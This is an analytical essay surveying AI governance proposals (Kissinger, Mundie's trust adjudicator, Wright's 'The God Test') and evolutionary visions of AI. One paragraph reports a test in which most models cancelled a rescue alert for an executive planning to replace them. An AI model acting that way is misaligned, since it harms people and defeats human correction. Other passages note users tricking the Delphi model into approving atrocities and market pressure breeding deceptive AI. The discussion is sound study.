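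This comparison is half right. A system can describe fear without feeling any, just as an actor can speak Hamlet's lines without grieving. But Hamlet will never do anything that Shakespeare did not write, whereas an AI system can respond to a situation that nobody has met before and act on its response. The requirement of mortality is odder. Elsewhere, *Genesis* expresses the hope that gene editing may conquer "mortality itself", and few people would think that children made immortal this way had less dignity than their grandparents. So the case against AI having dignity depends on whether it has feelings and desires. Present systems may well have neither, but that is a factual question, and *Genesis* offers no evidence on it. The book does allow that AI might one day belong to a separate category with a dignity of its own.

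The definition also falls short as a rule for machines because it identifies who has dignity but not how to treat them. If a hospital uses AI to decide which of two patients gets its last ventilator, the definition does not help, because both have dignity. Kant's principle at least rules out some actions, such as killing one patient to give organs to five others. The paper expresses the hope that machines might acquire mercy from the idea of dignity, either as a built-in assumption or through training, but it does not explain how.

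### The AI security dilemma

The authors think states may not wait for an answer to such questions. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024), in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay that shares passages with the book, describe an "existential security dilemma". A security dilemma is a situation in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe. Their version runs roughly as follows:

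1. A government concludes that whoever gets superintelligence first will try to stop anyone else from getting it.
2. It assumes that its rival has reached the same conclusion.
3. Both sides hide their progress, and may even publish false research to mislead each other.
4. Neither side can then tell who is ahead, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order anyway.
5. Each side plans for the worst, puts speed and secrecy before safety, and may deploy AI too early as a deterrent.
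6. A side that believes it is losing tries to sabotage the other's programme, or attacks it.

Both the secrecy and the sabotage have precedents. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the Americans and the British had suddenly stopped publishing papers on fission, and realized that the Americans were building an atomic bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm, uncovered in 2010, is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The book adds that a weaker state might strike first even if it had misjudged how close its rival was.

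The first step is the most doubtful. The authors themselves expect several superintelligences rather than one, and they warn that an apparent lead may be "illusory". But the dilemma only needs leaders who believe in a decisive lead, as President Trump seems to. He told reporters in July 2026 that in the AI race, "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", as Greminger (2026) reports in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

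In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race for it. A race would risk a great-power war, loss of control over the system and the undermining of liberal democracy, so a state that cares about survival should not want one. They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a made-up example of the difference, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half. If racing alone instead gets 5, racing is worth 4*p* + 1, which is more than 4*p* however much one side trusts the other, and the situation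 is a prisoner's dilemma.

The case for arms control therefore depends on what leaders expect to happen if one side wins the race to AGI. Inspections and promises can change what leaders do if they think the winner would probably lose control of its own machine, but leaders who expect the winner to rule the world safely would use inspections only to decide when to cheat.

### Kissinger and Allison's proposal for arms control

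In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2023) compare calls for a six-month pause in AI development, or for a global body to control AI, to a failed plan from 1946. The United States had proposed handing its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority and forbidding every nation to build its own, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison think no great power will give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Narrower agreements did succeed later, including a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and limits on missile launchers, because each side gained from the other's restraint.

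Their own plan starts with a private conversation in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping would each explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was keeping its companies from exporting the danger. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise them. In the United States, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests for extreme risks before a company released a new model. Formal negotiations would come later and lead to an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

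*The Path to AI Arms Control* acknowledges that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, much of its progress is invisible, and it moves too fast for talks that last decades. Invisible progress is a particular problem for the proposed agency, because nuclear inspectors can track uranium and centrifuges. The closest equivalent in AI is large data centres, and Kissinger and Allison do want companies to keep assessing the computing power that training requires. But inspectors who counted chips would miss a new method that achieved the same result with half as many.

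Biden and Xi met in California a month after the essay appeared. Reiss describes the two countries' AI meetings in 2024 as unproductive. In November 2024, they issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which was a real result but fell far short of creating an inspection agency. Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it was their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

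Reiss summarises two proposals from *Genesis*. An international body could license the facilities that produce AI and regulate how they operate, or the United States and China could write a joint protocol for managing AI's dangers. Reiss asks whether a member that used AI to crush dissent would still receive the body's benefits, and how the body would punish violators. He also doubts that other countries would accept a junior position forever. *Genesis* concedes that a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort".

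### Mundie's trust adjudicator

Mundie wants to build oversight into the machines themselves, since people and treaties may be too slow. The columnist Thomas Friedman set out the plan in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* in 2025, after a year of conversations with him. Friedman and Mundie introduce it with a history of the world in three epochs. The Age of Tools lasted until the printing press, the Age of Information ran from the press to the early twentieth century and programmable computing, and the Age of Intelligence began in the late 2010s. Friedman compares ideas in the three ages to ice, water and steam, and puts the present temperature at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree below boiling.

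The scheme is only "for explanatory purposes", as Friedman says. It leaves most of the twentieth century out of any epoch, even though the first programmable computers date from the 1940s. Steam is also an odd image for a change Friedman calls irreversible, because steam condenses back into water. The metaphor does convey why he thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons. A few governments owned the bomb, whereas AI will be in toasters, cars and pacemakers, so each country will have to decide whether to trust the other's products.

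Mundie's first principle is that "only AI can regulate AI", because people are too slow. Every AI system that the two countries build would therefore contain a component called a trust adjudicator, which would work like this:

1. A person or an AI system proposes an action.
2. The adjudicator checks the action against the written laws of the country concerned, such as those against theft, fraud and murder.
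3. If no written law applies, the adjudicator checks the action against doxa, Mundie's term for unwritten moral beliefs that are widely shared, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.
4. The adjudicator allows the action or blocks it before the system can carry it out.

Neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. The United States and China would set up three working groups to carry out the plan. One would work on applying the trust system across different models and platforms, and another on the laws and regulations needed to adopt it. The third, a diplomatic group, would bring in other countries and protect members from those that refused to join. Countries outside the arrangement would have to comply if they wanted to trade with members or connect to their systems.

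The scheme was already changing in June 2025, when a summary of Mundie (2025), in *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, listed natural law as a separate layer between positive law (the laws governments enact) and doxa. Friedman's column does not include natural law, which traditionally means moral principles that hold regardless of what governments enact.

Mundie and a few colleagues trained a language model in basic moral reasoning, using 200 fables from two countries, to find out whether a machine could learn doxa. Friedman reports that the experiment was small and "showed promise", but gives no scores or comparison with an untrained model. The evidence is so far anecdotal, as no detailed results seem to have followed.

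### When two countries' laws conflict

Friedman's example of an AI product is a Chinese-made artificial hip that analyzes its owner's movements and adjusts itself. Suppose a patient in Ohio sues the manufacturer after hers fails. The records that would show what went wrong are on a server in Shanghai. An American court orders the company to produce them, and the company's AI system, which contains a trust adjudicator, proposes to send them.

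American law requires the transfer, but Chinese law forbids it. The Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about a French aircraft maker, that an American court can order a party to hand over evidence even if a foreign law prohibits it. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. Friedman wants AI to obey the rules of its "host country" wherever it was made, but that doesn't resolve the conflict when the hip is in Ohio and the server is in Shanghai.

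The procedure gives no answer here, because it uses doxa only where no law applies, and in this case two laws apply and contradict each other. Using doxa anyway would not help much. Honesty and fairness to the patient favour sending the records, but obeying the law of one's own country is also a widely shared moral belief.

The adjudicator cannot avoid breaking the law by blocking the transfer, because refusing is also illegal in the United States. In 2019 an American judge held three Chinese banks in contempt, with fines of $50,000 a day, for withholding records in an investigation into North Korean finances. The banks had argued that Chinese law prevented them from complying. The two governments would have to decide whose courts come first before engineers could program a rule to settle such cases, for instance that the law of the injured person's country prevails.

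A worse problem arises when the law is clear. If a government made it legal to use AI to identify and detain peaceful protesters, the action would pass the legal check and the adjudicator would never consult doxa. *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, Coleman's favourable review of *Genesis*, stresses the book's warning that autocratic governments already use AI for mass surveillance and predictive policing. *Genesis* proposes dignity as a minimum standard for every country's rules, but Mundie's procedure, as Friedman describes it, makes each country's own rules the foundation. A layer of natural law could fix this if it overrode national law, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

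### Whether machines can learn a common morality

The plan also assumes that a common morality exists, that engineers can extract it from human culture and encode it in a machine, and that someone can enforce the result.

There is fairly good evidence that a common morality exists. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. They found 962 passages recording such judgements, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not intimidated.

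But agreement that several things are good does not settle which should give way when they conflict. The Moral Machine study, the largest on that question, asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied considerably, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so their answers may not represent what whole nations think. Still, the results suggest that common morality stops giving clear answers at about the point where goods conflict, which is when an adjudicator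 would need it most.

Extracting morality from opinion also brings in beliefs that should perhaps be left out. One of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine study was to choose between people by age, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not do. A similar concern applies to "doxa", which Plato used to mean mere opinion, in contrast with knowledge. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who gave the word its modern use in anthropology, used it for what a society takes so much for granted that nobody mentions it. Such assumptions can include the subordination of women as well as the value of honesty.

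Fables need interpretation too. In Aesop's story of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant lets a hungry neighbour starve, and a model could learn either thrift or cruelty from it. Friedman says he learned that lying is wrong from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, which an early biographer almost certainly made up.

Researchers had tried encoding morality on a much larger scale before Mundie's experiment. *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes a model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. People agreed with most of its verdicts. But when the researchers put an early version online in 2021, users soon got it to approve of terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everybody happy. This is a serious weakness in a component meant to stop people with bad intentions.

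Later language models are far more fluent about morality. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. These ratings measured how good the advice seemed. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so a model could reverse its advice when asked whether to refrain from something instead of whether to do it. The models also favoured inaction more than people did. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but an adjudicator that routinely answers yes or no would be especially exposed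 to these biases.

A model may also give good moral answers and still act badly. Friedman quotes a Bloomberg article about a test by researchers working with Anthropic. In the test, models learned that an executive who planned to replace them was unconscious in a dangerously hot server room. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert, although their instructions allowed them to cancel only false alarms. The test was highly artificial and does not show how often models would behave this way in real use. But one model called the cancellation "a clear strategic necessity", so confusion about what was happening is an unlikely explanation.

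Some philosophers doubt that a machine can make moral judgements. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, raises this doubt about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which instructs Claude to use its judgement when values conflict. Claude cannot follow that instruction if it has no moral judgement. According to Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield put a related point to Mundie at Oxford. Summerfield argued that human norms and conscience grow out of human senses and instincts, and asked how a rule-following AI without those senses and instincts could keep to human values.

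Mundie answered that doxa could anchor the rules. That does not quite meet the objection, because Lang's write-up describes doxa as "ineffable", and Summerfield was asking how to convey that sort of thing. A better reply is that an adjudicator needs only to give the right verdicts, not to understand what it is judging. This works for familiar cases, where people can check the verdicts against their own, but it is much less reassuring for new cases, which AI is likely to produce often.

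Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Friedman's main fear is that AI will "super-empower" criminals and terrorists, and he notes that open-source models make the technology available to anyone. The penalty for leaving out the adjudicator is exclusion from trade with the United States and China. That might well persuade a maker of artificial hips, but a terrorist with no exports to lose could still download a model and remove its safeguards.

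The plan makes more sense for ordinary commerce. Mundie told Starling Insights that if countries can deal with untrusted technology only by banning it, they are on a path to "autarky and isolationism". Even if it stopped no criminals, an agreed test for imported products could prevent some of that isolation.

### Who checks the adjudicator

If only AI can regulate AI, the adjudicator needs a regulator too, which would also have to be an AI. *Genesis* makes the milder claim that AI may be the only thing able to manage some of AI's risks, and expresses the hope that people will accept its impartiality as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator's. But either spouse can check a mediator's record and dismiss one who favours the other. Both also know that the mediator does not stand to gain from the settlement.

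People would have to check the adjudicator by a slower method, such as writing its rules in advance and auditing a sample of its decisions. Even a very good adjudicator would need these checks, because if it made one mistake in every 10,000 decisions and judged a billion actions a day, it would make 100,000 mistakes daily. Most would probably be harmless, but attackers could search for the harmful ones and exploit them repeatedly. If every product used the same adjudicator, they would all share its flaws.

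The philosopher Philipp Koralus raised a similar worry at the Oxford event, where Mundie seemed to favour a single AI that combined the wisdom of the masses. Koralus replied that collective intelligence comes from many independent people adapting to their circumstances, and that many citizens with their own AI advisers might do better than one machine philosopher. Mundie accepted that competing developers would probably produce several such systems. Independent adjudicators could catch one another's errors, though less reliably if their developers trained them all on the same material.

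Deciding who controls the adjudicator is as difficult as making it accurate. It would need updates, and whoever made them could change what every car, hospital and power grid in both countries could do. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other hold that power, and each would suspect a joint body of leaking to the other side. The two countries would therefore need a good deal of trust before they could install the adjudicator, which is supposed to create trust between them.

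### What reviewers and Fu Ying made of the books

Reviewers of *Genesis* complained mostly that it was vague. Publishers Weekly (2024) found little evidence and much speculation in the book, and called its advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out". This is a little harsh, since the book offers a definition of dignity and lists some of its faults, but it is fair about the book's practical advice. Kirkus Reviews (2024) was kinder and found "astute if often oddball insights". The New York Journal of Books reviewer thought that the book strayed into "techno-theological territory" and that deference to Kissinger had blunted its criticism. Mundie's adjudicator is specific enough for people to find its faults.

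Trevor Quirk's review for The Hedgehog Review, "Perplexity" (2025), asks in its subtitle why technology's promise to relieve drudgery is not enough. *Genesis* promises much more than relief from drudgery, including an abundance in which people work only "for pleasure and pride". It argues that this poses no great danger, because the rich and the retired already live without needing to work. But most retired people have decades of work behind them, and *Genesis* says little about how a twenty-year-old would fare.

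Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, discussed AI with Kissinger and Schmidt in Beijing in 2019. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, a review of their earlier book *The Age of AI*, she objects that its arguments and historical examples are largely Western and that it pays little attention to developing countries. The same is true of the dignity section of *Genesis*, which draws on Kant, Schopenhauer and Shakespeare. Fu also says that appeals for cooperation do not reflect American policy, since the United States restricts China's access to technology and shows little interest in joint governance. She is less reliable on China, whose AI rules she praises at length without mentioning censorship or the surveillance of dissidents.

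Fu describes a more modest way to find common rules. Since October 2019, scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have worked together on AI-enabled weapons. They propose building the laws of war into such weapons and forbidding attacks on nuclear power plants and large dams. The two sides can agree that an AI should not bomb a dam without a theory of dignity or a universal doxa, and their reasons can be entirely different. Such agreements cover only a small part of what machines might do, but they require far less of the two governments than Mundie's plan does.

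## AGI as the next stage of evolution

Kissinger, Mundie and Fu Ying treat AI as something that states and companies own and will have to control. Other writers see AI as an event in the history of life, comparable to the first cells or the first brains. This idea began in theology, before the electronic computer existed.

### Teilhard's noosphere and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. The journalist Robert Wright tells Kuo in *But China!* that Teilhard coined the word "noosphere" in 1923 for a layer of shared thought around the Earth. He formed it from the Greek for mind, by analogy with "biosphere". His superiors did not let him publish his fullest account, *The Phenomenon of Man*, so it appeared only after his death. He argued that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. In his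 view, humans had spread across a planet of limited size, and as their numbers grew, crowding forced them to organise. He thought trade, science and radio were joining their minds into something like a single brain. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) quotes his description of the world's communications in the 1940s as a "generalized nervous system".

Teilhard expected this process to end at the Omega Point, where human minds converge with one another and with God. For him, Omega is God, not a machine, so it already exists and draws evolution towards itself. He thought that people who reach it remain distinct persons, because love unites them without dissolving them. Fossil evidence could not establish any of these claims. The biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as nonsense in 1961, and the Vatican warned in 1962 that Teilhard's works contained serious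 errors. His remarks about communications have held up better, since he described a worldwide network of minds decades before the internet.

### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good also predicted a climax, but one without God and with little part in it for most of humanity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In notes from 1998, he suspected that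 "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

Good's argument also assumes that designers get better at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it, and the first takes a year to design its successor. If every step is equally hard, the steps take a year, six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series takes two years in total. If each step is twice as hard as the last, every step takes a year and progress is fast but steady. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 1, 1.5, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but only evidence can show which case is closest to the truth, and some may come soon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI that goes far beyond*, reports that Anthropic has publicly acknowledged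 that AI systems may be close to improving themselves.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this explosion the singularity and described four routes to it. In one, large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, an idea close to Teilhard's noosphere without the theology. If Vinge was right that nobody can see past the singularity, nobody can predict whether it will be good or bad. Wright rejects this view of the future as unknowable, writing in the opening chapter of his book that the alternative paths ahead "are discernible".

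### Kurzweil's epochs and dates

Ray Kurzweil went much further than Vinge in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he fitted AI into a history of the universe in six epochs. Each begins when information finds a new home:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology, with information in hardware and software.
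5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads through its matter and energy.

The fifth epoch starts with the singularity, which Kurzweil dated to 2045. He calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029, and he kept both dates in a sequel published in 2024. The forecasts he made in 1999 and 2005 have had a mixed record.

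| Kurzweil's prediction | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speaking to computers | 2009 | Most people still type |
| Glasses and contact lenses replace ordinary screens | 2019 | Phones and laptops are still the norm |
| $1,000 buys the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2020 | A graphics card of 2020 fell short by a factor of about 200 |
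| A machine passes the Turing test by conversing like a person | 2029 | A model passed a five-minute version in 2025; Kurzweil's own bet on the question requires two-hour interviews |
| Microscopic robots work in the bloodstream | End of the 2020s | None is in medical use |
| The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's date of 2029 seemed eccentric in 2005 and now seems cautious to those, such as OpenAI's president, who think AGI has already arrived. But he derived his dates from a forecast of the falling price of computing, which was less accurate than the AGI forecast he based on it. He was also much too hopeful about the body. Machine intelligence has arrived largely without the merger of humans and machines that defines his fifth epoch, and only a small number of patients have electrodes in their brains. James Lovelock's *Novacene* (2019) predicts no such merger. Lovelock expected AI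 to succeed humanity as the leading form of life, and to look after plants and animals because it too would need a cool planet.

Kurzweil supports his scheme of epochs with a chart on which the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, shrink towards zero. The shape of the chart depends on who picks the events. People remember far more about the past century than about any century of the Bronze Age, so almost any list of major events will seem to speed up as it approaches the present. Robert Geraci reads the scheme as a religious apocalypse.

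### Wright's argument in *The God Test*

Wright brings Teilhard's global brain and modern AI together in *The God Test*, published in June 2026. He told Rozenshtein and Wright's listeners that the title refers mainly to the kind of test the Bible describes, in which people can have salvation but must first "shape up". His argument has four premises:

1. Evolution builds larger and larger cooperating systems. Cells joined to form organisms and organisms formed societies, and human culture has since carried the process from bands of hunter-gatherers to a global economy.
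2. AI is the climax of that process. It is a new kind of intelligence, and it has arrived just as a global brain is forming, some of whose neurons will be silicon.
3. Only global cooperation can meet AI's dangers, because an engineered virus or a self-copying hacking program can cross any border.
4. Cooperation on that scale requires moral improvement, above all less of the tribal habit of assuming that one's own side is right.

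He concludes that humanity must become better or run an uncomfortably high risk of catastrophe.

The third and fourth premises would support this conclusion by themselves, and someone who thought evolution entirely aimless could accept both. When Rozenshtein asked what the cosmic view added, Wright answered that it helps people appreciate the size of the moment and the strength of the forces behind AI. The claim about forces is factual and depends on what Wright means by evolution.

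Wright compares the training of language models to mutation and natural selection. An unsigned blog review, Finite Ape's *The God Test*, objects that natural selection chooses among variants that arose by chance, whereas training calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the model's errors. Engineers also chose the design and the goal. The objection is sound, and Wright's comparison makes training seem more mysterious than it is. He also describes selection in the marketplace, and this argument is stronger. In *The God We Deserve*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he argues that customers don't want a perfectly honest AI. Someone selling a house, for example, wants an agent that won't reveal how badly they need the money. Companies that train models to please such customers could produce skilled deceivers without anyone intending it. In his review, Bayesian Investor's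 *The God Test*, the investor Peter McCluskey accepts that this pressure is real but doesn't see why it should be more dangerous than AI pursuing goals of its own, which is an older worry.

On the basis of this argument, Wright wants AI companies to slow down, and he calls regulation's tendency to delay innovation, the usual complaint against it, "a feature, not a bug". He also wants the United States to stop racing China, a contest he described to Lichtenberg as a "suicidal ideology". He proposes that international bodies govern AI with as little central power as the technology allows, because a world state that turned tyrannical would have no rivals. He thinks inspections alone would not establish trust, so he also calls for "organic transparency", the knowledge that countries gain of each other through trade, shared science and good relations. He wants individuals to practise "cognitive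 empathy", understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sympathising. For this he recommends mindfulness meditation and AI assistants that explain the other side of a quarrel.

He sees less choice about the outcome. "There's going to be a global brain in the end", he writes, and people can decide only whether to build it carefully or stumble into it during a crisis.

Publishers Weekly praises *The God Test* (2026) for its "accessible overview" of AI but finds the book "unconvincing" and its solutions "overly simplistic". McCluskey, who sympathises with Wright's aim, also wanted more detail, such as how companies could train AI to encourage introspection. These complaints are fair, because Wright describes the kind of world order he would like but says very little about who should sign which agreements or how anyone would detect cheating.

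### Whether evolution has a direction

Jacob Bacharach, reviewing the book for The New Republic, calls Wright's view of evolution "mostly hokum". He points out that bacteria, worms and crabs still exist, and that many simple creatures evolved recently. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had made the classic version of this argument decades earlier. "There is no progress in evolution", he said in *The Pattern of Life's History*, a chapter first published in 1995, adding that much of evolution moves toward less complexity.

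Gould explained evolution's apparent trend towards complexity by comparing it to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side, an analogy that Wright (1999) recounts in an essay attacking him. The drunkard is equally likely to step towards the wall or away from it, but he cannot pass the wall, which represents the least complexity a living thing can have. If a million drunkards start at the wall and take 10,000 steps each, they will end up about 80 paces away on average, and the farthest will probably be nearly 500 paces away. The most likely place to find any one of them is still beside the wall. For Gould, bacteria are like the many drunkards near the wall, and human beings are like one of the few far from it. Average and maximum complexity both rise, although no step favours complexity.

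Wright replies that a living thing's surroundings consist mostly of other living things, which evolve in response to it. Some beetles evolved a scalding chemical spray against predators, and skunks then evolved a way to make the beetles use up the spray before eating them. Each such advance favors another in response. Wright cites Harry Jerison, a specialist in fossil brains, who found that in North America the brains of both predators and prey grew relative to their bodies over tens of millions of years. In South America, where Wright says comparable plant-eaters faced no predators, brains hardly grew. In his view, humans were lucky, but some intelligent species was likely to appear, just as a lottery winner is lucky even though somebody was likely to win.

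Both sides can be right, because arms races can push particular lineages towards larger brains while life as a whole drifts as Gould described. A fair test is to count how often lineages well away from the wall become more complex and how often they become less so. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea did this for the backbones of mammals in the 1990s and found no bias either way. Because he studied backbones rather than brains, his result does not refute Wright, but it is evidence against a general law of increasing complexity. The survival of bacteria, which Bacharach cites, is weaker evidence, because Wright never claimed that every lineage becomes more complex.

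The lottery argument depends on how often each step has evolved. Chorost (2012) presents convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution, as a partial rerun of the tape of life. Eyes, wings and multicellular bodies have all evolved several times. But a species that builds computers has evolved only once in almost four billion years, and it is hard to estimate odds from a single case, especially for members of that species.

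### From direction to purpose

Even if evolution has a direction, that would not give it a purpose, and Wright mostly avoids claiming that it does. Bacharach describes him as convinced that evolution has a purpose, but Wright told Johnson, in *Robert Wright wrestles with the magnitude—and morality—of AI*, only that it is "not crazy to speculate" about one. Unlike Teilhard, he holds that natural selection is the only force at work. Still, Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* (2026) describes purpose as possibly the most contentious part of the book.

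In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) compares life on Earth to a squirrel, which grows from a fertilised egg into an animal whose parts work together. Biologists can describe every step of that growth and still need natural selection to explain why such eggs exist. He reasons that life on Earth has also developed from a simple start into a system with working parts, and now with something like a brain, so the first living molecules may need a further explanation too. That explanation might be a designer or some larger process of selection among universes.

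The comparison fails at an important point, since nobody has seen a second biosphere, let alone a parent of this one. Biologists can explain squirrel eggs because there have been countless squirrels, which inherit traits and leave different numbers of young. Wright concedes that the evidence is much weaker than for squirrels, but without other biospheres to compare, it is hard to say what would count as evidence.

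Even if evolution has a purpose, that purpose may not be good. In *Creationism For Liberals*, a review of an earlier book by Wright in The New Republic, the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that growing complexity is not the same as progress, and that in an arms race every gain for cheetahs is a loss for gazelles. This is awkward for Wright, who uses arms races to explain why evolution has a direction and then asks people to end one. Wright answers that conflict and cooperation have worked together, since rivalry between groups rewards cooperation within them. That may well be true of the past, but a global community would have no rival group to hold it together.

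### From shared danger to cooperation

Wright hopes that AI itself could serve as the rival. Bacharach would also like stronger international institutions, but he feels "a tingle of well-earned doubt". He writes that the threat of nuclear war has existed for eighty years and has made people "neither wiser nor more cooperative". The critic George Scialabba (2026) agrees with Wright that governing AI internationally is a "no-brainer", but adds that so were nuclear disarmament sixty years ago and cutting greenhouse gases thirty years ago.

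Bacharach overstates his case. Nuclear danger did lead to treaties, inspections and far fewer warheads, though not disarmament. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. Complying was relatively cheap, because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were on the way. Restricting AI would be much more expensive. As Finite Ape points out, two countries that both give up a bomb may be no worse off, whereas a country that holds back on AI gives up profits and useful services every day.

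Wright answered this in interviews when the book came out. He told Johnson that natural selection shaped people to fear animals and enemies, not abstractions such as a changing climate, and that AI seems alive enough to trigger that older fear. He also pointed to a new dialogue between the United States and China on AI safety, and to President Trump's decision to have the government vet powerful models, though Trump had mocked a similar policy under Biden. Wright argues that success is necessary but does not claim it is likely.

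The psychology is plausible, but an enemy unites people best when it is external. AI will be working inside every country, often for that country's own government, and each side may find it easier to fear the other side's AI than AI in general. The September Quinnipiac poll also suggests this. More Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, and fear of other people is the tribal feeling that Wright wants to overcome.

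Wright's claim that cooperation requires moral improvement is probably too strong. McCluskey takes the proposal seriously because about twenty years of meditation have, he says, helped him notice and moderate his tribal motives, but he still thinks the outcome will depend heavily on luck. Billions of people are unlikely to take up meditation in time, but they may not need to. Cognitive empathy is more a skill than a virtue, since swindlers can use it as well as diplomats can, and it is mainly the people negotiating a treaty who need it. Wright cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev each worked out what the other could accept. Within a year their governments had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The crisis had badly frightened both countries without making either noticeably more enlightened. Wright told Lichtenberg he hopes it will not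 take a catastrophe this time.

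## How technology leaders speak of salvation, catastrophe and maturity

Like Robert Wright, some people who build AI describe it as a test of humanity. In January 2026, five months before Wright's book came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that would "test who we are as a species". People who build AI, fund it or campaign against it tell three main stories about what lies ahead. The first is about deliverance by AI from disease, poverty and drudgery, and the second is about destruction. In the third, humanity goes through a dangerous period and either grows up or dies.

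Four texts tell these stories most fully. Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, describes salvation through abundance in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on his blog, and Amodei does the same at much greater length in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, predict destruction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is about the passage to maturity.

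| Text | What changes | By when | Who must act | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Intelligence and energy become abundant | The 2030s | AI companies, within broad limits that society sets | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Most diseases end and poverty falls | 5–10 years after "powerful AI", which could come in 2026 | AI companies and a coalition of democracies | Deny chips to adversaries and share the benefits with countries that join |
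| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | No date | The major powers | Ban the work by treaty and enforce the ban |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI becomes better than people at essentially everything | Perhaps 1–2 years from January 2026 | AI companies and democratic governments | Transparency laws, chip export controls, limits on state use of AI, higher taxes on the rich |

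### Deliverance through abundance

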